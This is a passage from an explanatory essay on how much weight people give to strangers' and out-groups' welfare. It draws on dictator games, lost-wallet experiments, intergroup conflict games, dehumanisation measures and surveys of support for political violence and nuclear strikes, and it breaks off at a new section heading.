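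The effect looks weaker than the 63-to-37 split in the World Poll partly because the tasks differ. In a division task, any money given to the friend is taken from the stranger's share, so even a slight preference affects the result. In the game, participants met each partner separately and could be generous to both. The partners also differed only in nationality, and none were relatives or friends.

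Self-interest and expectations also affect choices in the game. Participants expected more cooperation from compatriots, and those expectations went with greater favouritism, so some of the favouritism may reflect extra trust rather than extra concern. To test the effect of reputation, Romano and colleagues told participants that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. This made them more generous to everyone but did not change the gap between compatriots and others. The gap seemed to come more from favouring compatriots than from wanting to hurt foreigners. Romano, Balliet and colleagues had found the same in an earlier trust game (*Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, 2017).

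Favouritism is much better established than any explanation of why it varies between countries. In the game, its standard deviation was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so differences between nations made up about 1 percent of the variance. Romano and colleagues found no reliable link between favouritism and kinship, historical exposure to the Western Church, religiosity or the rule of law. The national rankings also agree only partly with those from the World Poll. Chinese participants showed strong favouritism in both studies and Nigerians showed little in both, but Venezuelans had the strongest favouritism in the game and were somewhat more universalist than most nations in the World Poll.

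### When partiality is a moral view

Many people who favour their own group think that they ought to. World Poll interviewers asked some respondents what they would give and others what was morally right, so nobody was trying to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The closer person's share was only 0.6 percentage points lower when the question was about what was right. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that moral views account for most of the favouritism. However, respondents asked what they would give may already have been thinking about what was right, since they could not keep the money and had little to tempt them. The result does not show that people who favour friends at work or in public office think they are right to do so.

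One defence of partiality comes from John Rawls, who argued in 1993 that people who cooperate under fair institutions have obligations to one another that they do not have to foreigners, because they obey the same laws and share the costs of the same institutions. This argument supports favouring a compatriot over a foreigner, but it gives no reason to favour a cousin over another citizen, which was the stronger habit in the survey. It also fits the finding that migrants from democracies treated people within their new country more equally without giving more to foreigners.

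Favouring family and friends needs a separate defence. Parents are responsible for children who depend on them, and friends build up expectations over years that it would be wrong to disappoint. Someone who treated a friend like a passer-by would arguably not be a friend. Partiality can also be justified impartially, because people understand the needs of those around them and can help them easily, so everyone may do better if each person looks after a few others. But that argument does not apply to the division task, where the recipients are equally well off and a dollar reaches either of them just as easily. A respondent who gives the friend more would have to justify it by the relationship itself.

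Communitarian philosophers, who think that shared ties are essential to a good life, add that universalism leaves people isolated. Enke and colleagues found some support for this, as American universalists reported having fewer friends, spending less time with them and feeling lonelier. But it is unclear which causes which, because people with few friends also have less reason to put friends first.

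All of these defences are compatible with giving strangers some weight. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons instead of sending the money abroad may still think he must pull a stranger's child out of a river, and that the stranger is equally right to put his own children first. His partiality becomes a failure of concern if he would let the child drown to get his daughter to her lesson on time. The survey cannot show how many people would go that far, because both recipients had the same standard of living, so respondents never had to weigh a friend's comfort against a stranger's urgent need.

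## How many people care about strangers at a cost to themselves

Division tasks can't identify people who place almost no weight on strangers' welfare, because respondents give up nothing by choosing an even split. To identify them, researchers have to give people a chance to help strangers at their own expense.

A single refusal to help a stranger is weaker evidence of indifference when helping costs more. The best-known experiment makes people give up a dollar for each dollar a stranger receives. At that price, a woman who values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents of her own will probably keep her money, and so will a man who wouldn't give up a cent to help a stranger.

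### The dictator game

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant, the "dictator", a sum such as $10 and asks how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The economist Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred of these experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis. Dictators gave away 28 percent on average. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything.

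Whether the 36 percent who gave nothing were indifferent to the stranger depends on how they thought about the money. If a dictator considers only the $10, the stranger starts with nothing, and by the logarithmic formula anyone with a positive weight should give at least a little. In that case the 36 percent are indifferent or hostile. But if dictators think of the $10 as a small addition to what they already own, and assume that the stranger owns about as much, then a dollar does each of them about the same good. Only people who care about a stranger almost as much as about themselves would then give anything, so those who gave nothing could have any weight up to nearly 1.

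The size of the payment seems to matter less. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 people divide £1 online. Some received real money, some had a one-in-ten chance of payment and some knew the money was imaginary. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, though choices varied less when the money was imaginary. The economist Gari Walkowitz found a bigger problem with a common shortcut, in which everyone decides as a dictator and learns only later who actually was one. People are more generous under that uncertainty, so experiments that use the shortcut make indifference look rarer.

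### Adding an option to take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports what happened when dictators could take money from a stranger as well as give it. The option to take should not have mattered to anyone who was giving out of concern for the stranger. Both players received $5, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share. When dictators could not take anything, 17 of 24 gave something. In another group, who could take $1, 16 of 46 gave. In a third group, who could take up to $5, 5 of 50 gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

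A fixed concern for strangers cannot explain this on its own. A dictator who gives $1 in the ordinary game prefers that to giving nothing. If she gave only out of such concern, she would like taking $1 even less than giving nothing, so the option to take would not tempt her. List suggests that the available choices change what people think others expect of them. In the ordinary game, keeping everything is the most selfish choice, and an authority figure has just handed over the money and asked about sharing it. Once taking is possible, keeping everything looks restrained. The economist Nicholas Bardsley published a similar result in 2008, from a game in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

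Engel's meta-analysis found that letting players take money from the recipient had no significant effect on how much they gave. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of attempts to check published findings, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalyzed his data and found that this option does reduce giving by a meaningful amount, though most of Engel's other results held up.

In another version of List's experiment, 72 percent of dictators passed up the chance to take an anonymous stranger's wages, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nearly everyone is selfish. Both players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, for which dictators earned $10 and the others $5. Dictators could again take up to $5. Of the 47 dictators, 3 gave money, 31 neither gave nor took, and 13 took money. Those who took nothing may have acted more out of respect for property than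 concern for the stranger. Later experiments also found that people are more reluctant to take money than eager to give it.

Earning the money also makes people less willing to give it away. In an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002), dictators earned their money in a quiz, and nobody, including the experimenters, could see what they chose. Between 92 and 97 percent kept everything. Nearly everybody looks indifferent by this test, but giving the recipient a dollar cost the dictator a full dollar, and the recipient was not obviously in need.

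### Games that nobody announced

In nearly all dictator games, the person dividing the money knows that someone is studying them. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes an experiment in Las Vegas in which Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tried to hide this from participants. One assistant stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. A second assistant approached someone waiting there alone, claimed to be late for a ride to the airport, and offered them $20 in leftover casino chips. He told some people that they could split the chips with the man on the phone however they liked. None of the 60 people, whether or not they were told this, gave the man any chips.

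Since none of the 60 people shared, the true rate of sharing in that situation is unlikely to be above 5 percent. But the situation was odd, because sharing the chips meant interrupting the phone call of a stranger who had done nothing to earn them and showed no sign of needing them. Readers raised similar objections on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Are all dictator game results artifacts*. One pointed out that many people dislike starting conversations with strangers. Another noted that the recipient in a laboratory has turned up and waited too, which gives him some claim to a share.

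In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) tested whether people in the Netherlands would forward envelopes that contained €10 and were addressed to somebody else. He gave them to students in a laboratory and to ordinary citizens in a laboratory and at home, and he also put them in the letterboxes of randomly chosen households that did not know they were in an experiment. About half of the people in each group forwarded the envelope. Being watched did not seem to make people more honest, and students forwarded it about as often as other citizens.

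Franzen and Pointner (2013), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, compared how the same people behaved in the laboratory and at home. Students in Cologne and Bern first played a dictator game in which they sealed vouchers in envelopes, so that neither the researchers nor the recipients could see what any individual had given. Between a month and two years later, each student received what seemed to be a misdelivered letter from a grandmother congratulating her grandson on his school grades. It contained a banknote worth as much as the sum in the earlier game. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 72 percent of those who had given something in the laboratory returned the letter, compared with 50 percent of those who had given nothing.

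About 52 percent of the students were generous both times, 14 percent were selfish both times, and the remaining third changed from one situation to the other. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 48 percent would have been generous twice and 9 percent selfish twice, so the students were only slightly more consistent than chance. Franzen and Pointner warn that those who were generous twice may only have wanted to look fair. In their earlier experiment, giving almost disappeared when a chance device completely hid each decision.

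Misdirected letters can also show whether people treat some strangers worse than others. Franzen and Pointner describe a British study from 1977 in which households with English surnames returned 88 percent of letters for a "Mr. Edward" but 55 percent of letters for a "Mr. Singh". Households with Asian backgrounds returned both equally often. In Northern Ireland in 1986, during the Troubles, Catholic households returned only 15 percent of letters addressed to a man with a Protestant name, while Protestant households treated Catholic and Protestant names alike. People who don't return a letter may be hostile to the addressee's group or just indifferent to it. Either way, people who would help most strangers may not help one from a particular group, so overall rates of helping strangers are a poor guide to how people treat an out-group.

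### Prosocial, individualist and competitive

Psychologists have their own test of how people weigh others' gains against their own, which they call social value orientation. In the most widely used version, a participant makes nine choices about points for themselves and for a stranger they will never meet. One of the choices looks like this:

| Option | Points for self | Points for the other | Type of person who chooses it |
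|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 480 | Prosocial |
| B | 540 | 280 | Individualist |
| C | 480 | 80 | Competitive |

Participants belong to a type if they make the choice that matches it at least six times out of nine. Au and Kwong (2004) averaged the results of 47 studies and found that about 46 percent of participants were prosocial, 38 percent were individualist, 12 percent were competitive, and the rest fitted no type.

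If each point is worth the same to everyone, each choice implies a range for the altruism weight. Someone who picks A over B gives up 60 points so that the other person gains 200, which makes sense only with a weight above 0.3. Someone who picks C over B gives up 60 points so that the other person loses 200, which requires a weight below −0.3. Everyone in between should pick B. The "individualists" who pick B therefore include people who are mildly kind, indifferent or mildly spiteful, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Choosing A doesn't prove much concern for the other person either, since some people simply like equal numbers.

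Taken literally, these answers mean that 12 percent of people would pay 30 cents to make a stranger a dollar poorer, which seems too high. Some participants probably treat the task as a contest, since option C puts them 400 points ahead of the other person and option B only 260, and points on a questionnaire don't make anyone poorer. Carelessness is not the main reason, because someone who picked at random would count as competitive only about 4 percent of the time. Experiments in which people pay to destroy someone else's money test spite more directly.

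### Seventeen thousand wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest field experiment on strangers. Research assistants handed more than 17,000 wallets to employees at the front desks of banks, hotels, post offices, museums and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries, saying they had found them nearby. Each transparent wallet held a key, a grocery list in the local language and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held money, worth $13.45 in the United States and adjusted for purchasing power elsewhere. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

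Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. According to the University of Michigan, employees reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In three countries the researchers also tried wallets with $94.14, and employees reported 72 percent of those, according to Scientific American. Security cameras and witnesses made no difference to how often employees reported a wallet.

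Members of the public expected people to keep more wallets as the sum grew, and 279 economists also failed to predict that more would be returned. Cohn and colleagues attribute the increase to concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief, both of which grow with the amount of money. They tested for concern for the owner by leaving the key out of some wallets, since a key is useful only to its owner. Employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had a key in it. That gap is the experiment's clearest evidence of concern, because keeping a stranger's key brings no profit and few people would think of it as theft.

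Forty percent of employees reported the wallet, but the other 60 percent were not necessarily indifferent. Some must have put it in a drawer and forgotten it, left it for a colleague, or assumed the owner would come back. For some who did report it, looking after lost property was part of the job, so reporting it was no great kindness. The experiment also did not test what people do with a wallet they find on the street.

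The differences between countries were more controversial. Smithsonian Magazine reports that people in Switzerland returned 74 percent of wallets without money and 79 percent of those with money, while people in China returned about 7 and 22 percent, the lowest rates overall. Critics objected that Chinese office workers seldom email strangers. In 2023 Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether the wallets could be recovered. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe* lists the result as mixed, because email replies were about as rare as before, but the number of wallets recovered showed much more honesty than the original study had suggested.

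Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn defended email as the better sign of honesty. In the new Chinese data, 88 percent of employees who had emailed returned the wallet complete, against 64 percent of those who had not. Among recovered wallets that had contained money, some was missing in 5 percent of cases when the employee had emailed and 13 percent when they had not, though that difference could be due to chance. These results support the critics at least as much, because a great many employees who sent no email had kept the wallet safe, even if they were somewhat less honest on average. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) adds that Chinese participants would much rather put a WeChat account than an email address on their belongings.

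An employee who keeps a wallet safe in a drawer shows honesty, but gives up only the money they might have stolen. Emailing the owner takes effort, so it is a better sign of concern, provided that people in that country consider email a normal way to contact someone. The original figures for China are therefore of little use for estimating either honesty or indifference.

### What people report about themselves

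Surveys can reach more people than field experiments, but they rely on what people say. To measure altruism, the Global Preferences Survey asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. It also asked how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received the equivalent of about €1,000. Falk, Becker and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, found that women gave more altruistic answers than men and that answers varied far more within countries than between them.

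The survey's published scores measure people's altruism relative to the world average, which is set to zero, not how much weight they give to others' welfare. A score of zero therefore means typical generosity, and a negative score means below-average generosity rather than hostility. Refusing to donate doesn't necessarily show indifference, because a respondent may care about strangers but distrust charities.

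Gallup asks people in its World Poll whether they helped a stranger in the past month. The Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation that publishes the results, reported that 55 percent worldwide said yes in 2020 and 62 percent in 2021. Values are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. People probably came across strangers more often as lockdowns ended, and the countries surveyed also changed slightly. Someone who said yes may have done no more than give directions.

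### The far end

A few people will give up a great deal for a stranger. Of more than 250 million American adults, only a few hundred a year give a kidney to someone they don't know. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists, and 176 members of the general population with similar demographics. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with their money and time, often for people far away.

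The organ donors and the effective altruists both cared more than the general population about outsiders, stigmatised people and even villains. The organ donors cared as much as anyone else about their family and friends, while the effective altruists cared somewhat less about theirs. So great concern for strangers does not have to come at the expense of family and friends.

The effective altruists and the organ donors differed most over whether it is acceptable to harm a few people to help many. The effective altruists agreed more than the general population did, by almost a full standard deviation, and the gap between them and the organ donors was larger still. They aren't hostile to the people harmed, since they do not want them to suffer. But a person can care a great deal about strangers and still be willing to sacrifice some of them.

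If the operation and its risks are as bad for the donor as losing six months of good life, and the recipient gains five years, an altruism weight of just over 0.1 is enough to justify giving a kidney. Many people who share money with strangers in experiments must have higher weights than that, if their choices reflect how much they care about strangers, yet almost none of them donate. Fear of surgery explains some of this, and most people have probably never considered donating. Failing to help is therefore weak evidence of indifference, even when helping would do far more good than harm.

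### How many people look indifferent

The share of people who fail to help ranges from about a third to everyone:

| Test | Share who did not help | Cost of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictator games (Engel) | 36% | A dollar per dollar |
| Dictator game with an option to take $5 (List) | 90% | A dollar per dollar |
| Casino chips in Las Vegas | 100% | A dollar per dollar, and an awkward conversation |
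| Social value orientation | About 50% | Around 30 cents per dollar |
| Misdirected letters (Franzen and Pointner) | 34% | The banknote and a trip to the postbox |
| Wallets without money (Cohn and colleagues) | 60% | A few minutes |
| Helping a stranger in the past month, 2021 | 38% | Anything from a minute to a large sum |

More people gave away money in ordinary dictator games than wrote a short email about a wallet, even though the email was a smaller sacrifice. How much weight people give to strangers' welfare therefore can't explain these results by itself. The dictator-game players had someone in front of them asking whether they would like to share, while the employees had other work to do and nobody to remind them. People also seem to feel more strongly about returning a stranger's property than about sharing a windfall with one. Much of the variation in the table therefore comes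 from the situation, and none of the percentages measures the share of people who don't care.

Observing the same people more than once gives a better estimate of how many are indifferent. In Franzen and Pointner's experiment, 27 percent of the students gave nothing in the laboratory and 34 percent kept the letter, but only 14 percent did both. Some of that 14 percent would presumably have helped on a third occasion, so probably fewer than one in seven of these students were indifferent. The figure could be higher, mainly because some of the others may have helped only to look decent to themselves or to anyone who might find out. To narrow the range, researchers would have to give the same people many chances to help that take little money or effort, with nobody watching.

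## How many people want to harm other groups

To find people who wish outsiders ill, researchers need tests that separate the choice to harm outsiders from the choice to neglect them. Many social scientists saw little need for such tests because they assumed that love of one's own group and hatred of others went together. The sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in 1906 that both come from the same struggle over scarce resources.

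In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, Brewer (1999) argues that attachment to one's own group and hostility toward outsiders are separate. She builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought that people first become attached to what is familiar and may then regard outsiders with anything from mild liking to hatred. Her best evidence is a study she and Donald Campbell carried out of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself as more honest, friendly and trustworthy than the others. Yet the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much social distance it wanted from other groups was almost exactly zero. With only 30 groups, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about -0.36 to 0.36.

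In laboratory experiments where researchers sort strangers into groups on some trivial basis, people give more of a reward to their own group. This favouritism almost disappears when they have to share out something unpleasant instead. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) add in *With malice toward none* that helping an advantaged group can produce unequal treatment as readily as harming a disadvantaged one, so discrimination is not in itself evidence of ill will.

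Brewer thinks many of the most virulent forms of racism come from hostility rather than favouritism toward one's own group. She does not claim that hatred is rare, and she thinks love of one's own group and hatred of others go together when a group feels threatened. In South Africa, for instance, Black people who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, but not toward English-speaking white people or white people in general.

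### A game with a harmless option

In an older laboratory game, two groups of three players compete. Each player can keep some money or pay it into a pool that benefits their own group and takes money from the other. Players who pay in might want to help their group, hurt the other group, or both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, separated the motives by adding a second pool, which helps the player's own group just as much but leaves the other group alone. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, later used these payoffs:

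| Choice | Chooser | Each of two group-mates | Each of three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +€40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help own group only | +€20 | +€20 | 0 |
| Help own group and harm the other | +€20 | +€20 | −€20 |

Players in the 2008 experiment put about 30 percent of what they could have contributed into the harmful pool when it was the only way to help their group, and about 6 percent when the harmless pool was also available. Most of what had looked like aggression therefore came from a wish to help group-mates. Weisel and Böhm report that the pattern also held in a later experiment, in which the groups had first hurt each other over several rounds with only the harmful pool.

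The payoffs show which altruism weights each choice implies. A player who helps only their own group gives up €20 so that two group-mates can gain €40 between them, which is worthwhile if the player's weight on group-mates is above 0.5. Switching from the harmless pool to the harmful one costs nothing, so anyone who contributes and gives the opponents even a slightly negative weight should switch. The game is therefore very sensitive to hostility among people who care about their own group, but much less so among people who don't. Someone who gave group-mates no weight would pay €20 to cost the opponents €60 only if their weight on the opponents was below about −0.33. With milder hostility, they would keep the money, as a purely selfish player would.

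### Real rivals

Players who met their group ten minutes earlier have little reason to hate another group, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, mostly through fan websites. They matched each fan's group against fans of the same club, a club with no special rivalry, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund fans. They then ran the game with 1,550 students who supported mainstream political parties. The students faced supporters of their own party, a natural coalition partner, a party on the other side of politics, or the NPD, a far-right party that most of them found morally objectionable.

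Some participants played a new version in which the second pool gave each opponent €20 instead of taking it. Helping the other group cost nothing extra, so a participant who chose to help only their own group was withholding a free gift. The table shows the share of contributors who chose the worse option for the other group, calculated from Weisel and Böhm's regression coefficients:

| Opposing group | Fans who harmed | Fans who withheld help | Students who harmed | Students who withheld help |
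|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same club or party | 33% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Mild rival | 22% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Strong rival | 33% | 68% | 17% | 33% |
| Far-right party | – | – | 49% | 85% |

Of all the fans, including those who kept their money, 23 percent chose to harm the other group, about four times the rate in the earlier laboratory games. They were as willing to harm fans of their own club as fans of their worst rival, so hatred of the rival club can't have been the main reason. Some probably wanted to beat whoever was on the other side, and some may not have understood the game, since a person choosing at random would pick the harmful pool a third of the time. The estimates are also rough, because each combination of game and opponent had only about 44 fans. Only six participants in the whole study received money for their decisions.

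Rivalry made fans much more likely to withhold help. If contributors who were indifferent to their rivals chose at random, half of them would have withheld the gift. Among fans facing a strong rival, 68 percent of contributors withheld it, so at least a third of those contributors must have preferred their rivals not to get the money. They put a negative weight on their rivals' welfare, though perhaps a tiny one. Yet rivalry made fans no more likely to take money from the same people. A single altruism weight cannot explain this, because losing €20 and not gaining €20 make a rival worse off by the same amount. People seem to follow a rule against doing harm, even when they have ill will they would otherwise act on.

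The rule was weaker against the far right. About half of the contributing students chose to take money from NPD supporters even though they could have helped their own group without doing so. Few of them would have looked hostile in any other part of the experiment, which suggests many people can be hostile to *some* group if they think its members are bad enough.

### Unwanted neighbours and the "ascent of man"

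Surveys reach many more people than games do, but they often measure attitudes that are further from a wish to harm. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart give respondents a list of groups and ask which they would not like to have as neighbours, according to Our World in Data's *Share who say they would not want neighbors of a different religion* (2026). The latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022.

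The answers depend heavily on the country and the group. UnHerd reports that 1 percent of people in Brazil and Sweden would not want a neighbour of another race, compared with 2 percent in the United Kingdom, 12 percent in Italy, 13 percent in Spain and 24 percent in Greece. The British figure was 10 percent in 1981. King's College London's *Love thy neighbour* found that Britons had also become more comfortable living next to gay people, immigrants and people with AIDS. According to Equaldex, a website that collects data on gay rights, an average of 41 percent of people across the countries in the survey still object to gay neighbours, though the share in Denmark is about 2 percent.

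Afrobarometer, an African survey, lets people say how much they would dislike having neighbours of another ethnicity. According to the World Bank's *Neighbours* (2020), about 4 percent of 45,823 respondents in 34 countries would strongly dislike it, and another 4 percent would somewhat dislike it. About 37 percent would not care either way.

People can object to living near a group without wanting it to suffer. Brewer points out that contempt and disgust usually lead people to avoid a group rather than attack it, and that groups have despised each other for long periods without fighting. Most people who want a group to suffer presumably don't want its members as neighbors, so the share who object to living near a group is a rough upper limit on the share who want it to suffer. The measured share may be too low because some people hide their prejudices from interviewers. On the World Values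 Survey question, inattentive respondents could lower it further by not mentioning anyone.

In *The ascent of man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) tried to measure a harsher attitude. They showed people the popular drawing of a crawling ape turning step by step into an upright modern human, and asked where on it the average member of various groups belonged. Bruneau (2018) reports that Americans and Europeans openly placed low-status groups, such as Muslims, further from the "fully evolved" end than their own group. Ratings became harsher immediately after terrorist attacks in Boston and London, and people who gave harsher ratings were more likely to support torture and violent retaliation.

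Later studies found the same attitude elsewhere. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza. Each side dehumanised the other to an extreme and about equal degree. Dehumanisation predicted hostility even after the researchers allowed for political ideology. In a study of four European countries, Bruneau and Kteily found that people dehumanised Muslim refugees more in Eastern Europe, especially the Czech Republic, than in Spain and Greece.

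The European study also casts doubt on whether a low rating expresses hatred. Respondents felt warmest toward their own nation, but rated several high-status foreign groups as equally evolved or more so. Bruneau thinks people probably use the drawing as a metaphor for superiority. *Don't worry, they get the idea* supports this reading, because removing any mention of evolution from the instructions did not change the ratings. A colonial missionary might have rated the people he lived among very low and still spent his life trying to feed and school them. Low ratings do correlate with support for violence, but they don't show how many respondents want a group to be harmed.

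### Support for political violence

Questions about violence come closer to measuring whether people want others to be hurt, but many of these questions also count people who don't. Westwood and colleagues reached their estimate of about 3 percent partly by separating attentive respondents from inattentive ones. In one of their experiments, respondents read about a politically motivated murder. Of those who could not say afterwards where it had happened, 34 percent called the murder justified, compared with 4 percent of the rest. More than 99 percent of the attentive respondents wanted the killer charged.

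Westwood and colleagues also removed the political motive from some of the stories. When a driver had hit a group of people, 21 percent of respondents called the attack justified whether or not the story mentioned politics. Ten percent called the murder justified when the story included the motive, and 7 percent did when it was left out. Much of the apparent support for political violence therefore has little to do with hostility toward the other party.

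Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, reply that forgetting the name of a state is a poor test of attention. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss small details and to approve of violence, so excluding everyone who fails the test removes some sincere answers. They also note that Westwood and colleagues mislabelled the states in their own supplementary material. Kalmoe and Mason think it is a mistake to look for one true level of support. Their own results ranged from 1 percent of people saying they had been physically aggressive over politics to 80 percent approving of the violence of the American Revolution.

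They are right that no single figure can describe support for violence. For estimating hostility, though, approval of the Revolution is beside the point, and Kalmoe and Mason agree that only a small minority gives violent answers to most questions. Recent American surveys show how much the wording matters:

| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims | 35.6% | UC Davis Health, 2025 |
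| "True American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country | 20% | PRRI, December 2025 |
| Assault is acceptable for a cause the respondent agrees with | 7% | Verasight, May 2026 |
| Killing an opponent who poses a clear danger to the country is justified | 5% | PRRI, December 2025 |
| Politicians are sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies | 5% | YouGov, April 2026 |
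| They support partisan murder | 1% | Polarization Research Lab, September 2025 |

The highest figure comes from UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026), which describes a survey of more than 8,000 adults. Respondents counted as supporters of political violence if they approved of violence for even one of the 20 aims. According to *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, which covers earlier rounds, the survey defines violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, and one of the aims was to stop police violence. Someone who would drag a police officer off a suspect could therefore count as a supporter.

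Far fewer people in the same survey were ready to commit violence themselves. Among Republicans who support Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 52 percent thought violence was justified for at least one aim, compared with 32 percent of strong Democrats. But the two groups barely differed in the share who were very or completely willing to kill someone for a political aim, which was 1.5 percent of the MAGA Republicans and 1.4 percent of the strong Democrats.

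Both PRRI figures come from *Political Violence in America* (2026), so differences between samples cannot explain the gap between 20 and 5 percent. Careless answers can't explain it either. Suppose 4 percent of respondents answered carelessly and half of them agreed with each statement. By the formula for careless responding, true support for killing a dangerous opponent would then be (0.05 − 0.04 × 0.5)/0.96, or about 3.1 percent. The same correction lowers agreement that patriots may have to resort to violence only from 20 percent to about 18.8 percent. If 10 percent were careless, support for killing would fall to zero, but about 17 percent would still agree with the statement about patriots. People who agree with that statement are mostly expressing alarm about the country or predicting trouble, and do not have a particular victim in mind.

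The remaining figures are also inexact. Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026) is based on only 504 people. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 84 percent said that politicians' calls for violence were never justified, and 11 percent were unsure. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) reports a survey from the week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, when people may have found it especially hard to admit that they approved of murder.

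Many more people accept harm to their opponents when the state inflicts it. In the PRRI survey, 12 percent would justify imprisoning a dangerous political opponent without trial, and 41 percent favoured taking away the citizenship of Americans "determined to be a threat to the country" and deporting them. These respondents may believe the targets are dangerous and want safety rather than suffering, but the people they would deport would lose their homes whatever the motive.

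### Killing foreign civilians in war

In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran in which a ground invasion would kill 20,000 more American soldiers. The United States could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Almost 60 percent of each group said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

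People can approve of the strike without wanting Iranians to die. Someone who judges the choice only by the lives lost will support the bomb if 20,000 soldiers matter more to them than the civilians it would kill. If it would kill 100,000 civilians, they must value each Iranian less than a fifth as much as each soldier, and if it would kill 2 million, less than a hundredth as much. People who supported the strike at 2 million deaths therefore seem close to indifferent to Iranian lives, unless they doubted the numbers or did not take them in, since most people have little feeling for the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million.

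When Sagan and Valentino asked which option respondents would prefer, rather than whether they would approve of the president's decision, about 56 percent chose the bomb when it would kill 100,000 people and 48 percent when it would kill 2 million. If many respondents were hostile, support should have risen with the number of deaths. The sample could still include a few hostile people.

In another version of the story, the United States could avoid both kinds of death by ending the war and letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a religious figure without political power. About 40 percent of respondents still preferred the bomb. The peace option reduced support for the strike by less than a third, whereas the harmless pool in the game by Halevy and colleagues, a similar option, reduced harmful contributions by four-fifths. The comparison isn't exact, because players in the game gave up nothing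 by sparing their opponents, while respondents who chose peace had to accept less than total victory and may have expected Iran to break the agreement. Still, someone who would kill 100,000 people to avoid that compromise gives their lives very little weight, if any.

Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, found that Americans who supported killing enemy civilians also tended to support harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty, and to blame the victims of such policies for what happened to them. Some of the support for the bomb may therefore reflect something worse than indifference, a belief that the civilians deserve it.

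Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reach a more optimistic conclusion in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated a version of the experiment in which the United States bombs the city with conventional weapons, and varied it to test the influence of law and ethics. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such a bombing in reality. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what the public would demand in a war. But many people may still approve of mass killing when told it is the way to save their own side, which is how governments at war usually present it.

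Most of the support seems to come from concern for American soldiers combined with very little concern for Iranians. Researchers could measure how much comes from hostility by asking respondents to choose between two strikes that would end the war equally fast and save equally many soldiers, but one of which would kill far more civilians. Only people who wanted the extra deaths would have a reason to choose the deadlier strike.

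### How much people think the other side hates them

People tend to overestimate their opponents' hostility. More in Common's *From Our Archives* (2026) describes research from 2020 in which 96 to 97 percent of Americans rejected attacks on political opponents, while supporters of each party thought that about half of the other side would support such attacks. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated their rivals' support for violence by 245 to 442 percent.

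People make the same error when they estimate how much the other side dislikes them. Moore-Berg and colleagues reported in 2020 that Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other about equally, but that each side thought the other's ill will was about twice as strong as it was.

People may overestimate violence partly for reasons unrelated to suspicion. When the true share is 3 percent, a guess can be at most 3 points too low but much further too high, so even innocent errors raise the average guess. Surveys that count careless answers as support, and news reports that repeat the results, give people another reason to guess high. Ill will is also easier to notice than its absence, because even a single attack makes the news.

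When Mernyk and colleagues told some participants how little their rivals actually supported violence, those participants became less supportive of it themselves. Part of the hostility that surveys measure therefore seems to depend on people overestimating the other side's support for violence.

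## How many people pay to make others worse off

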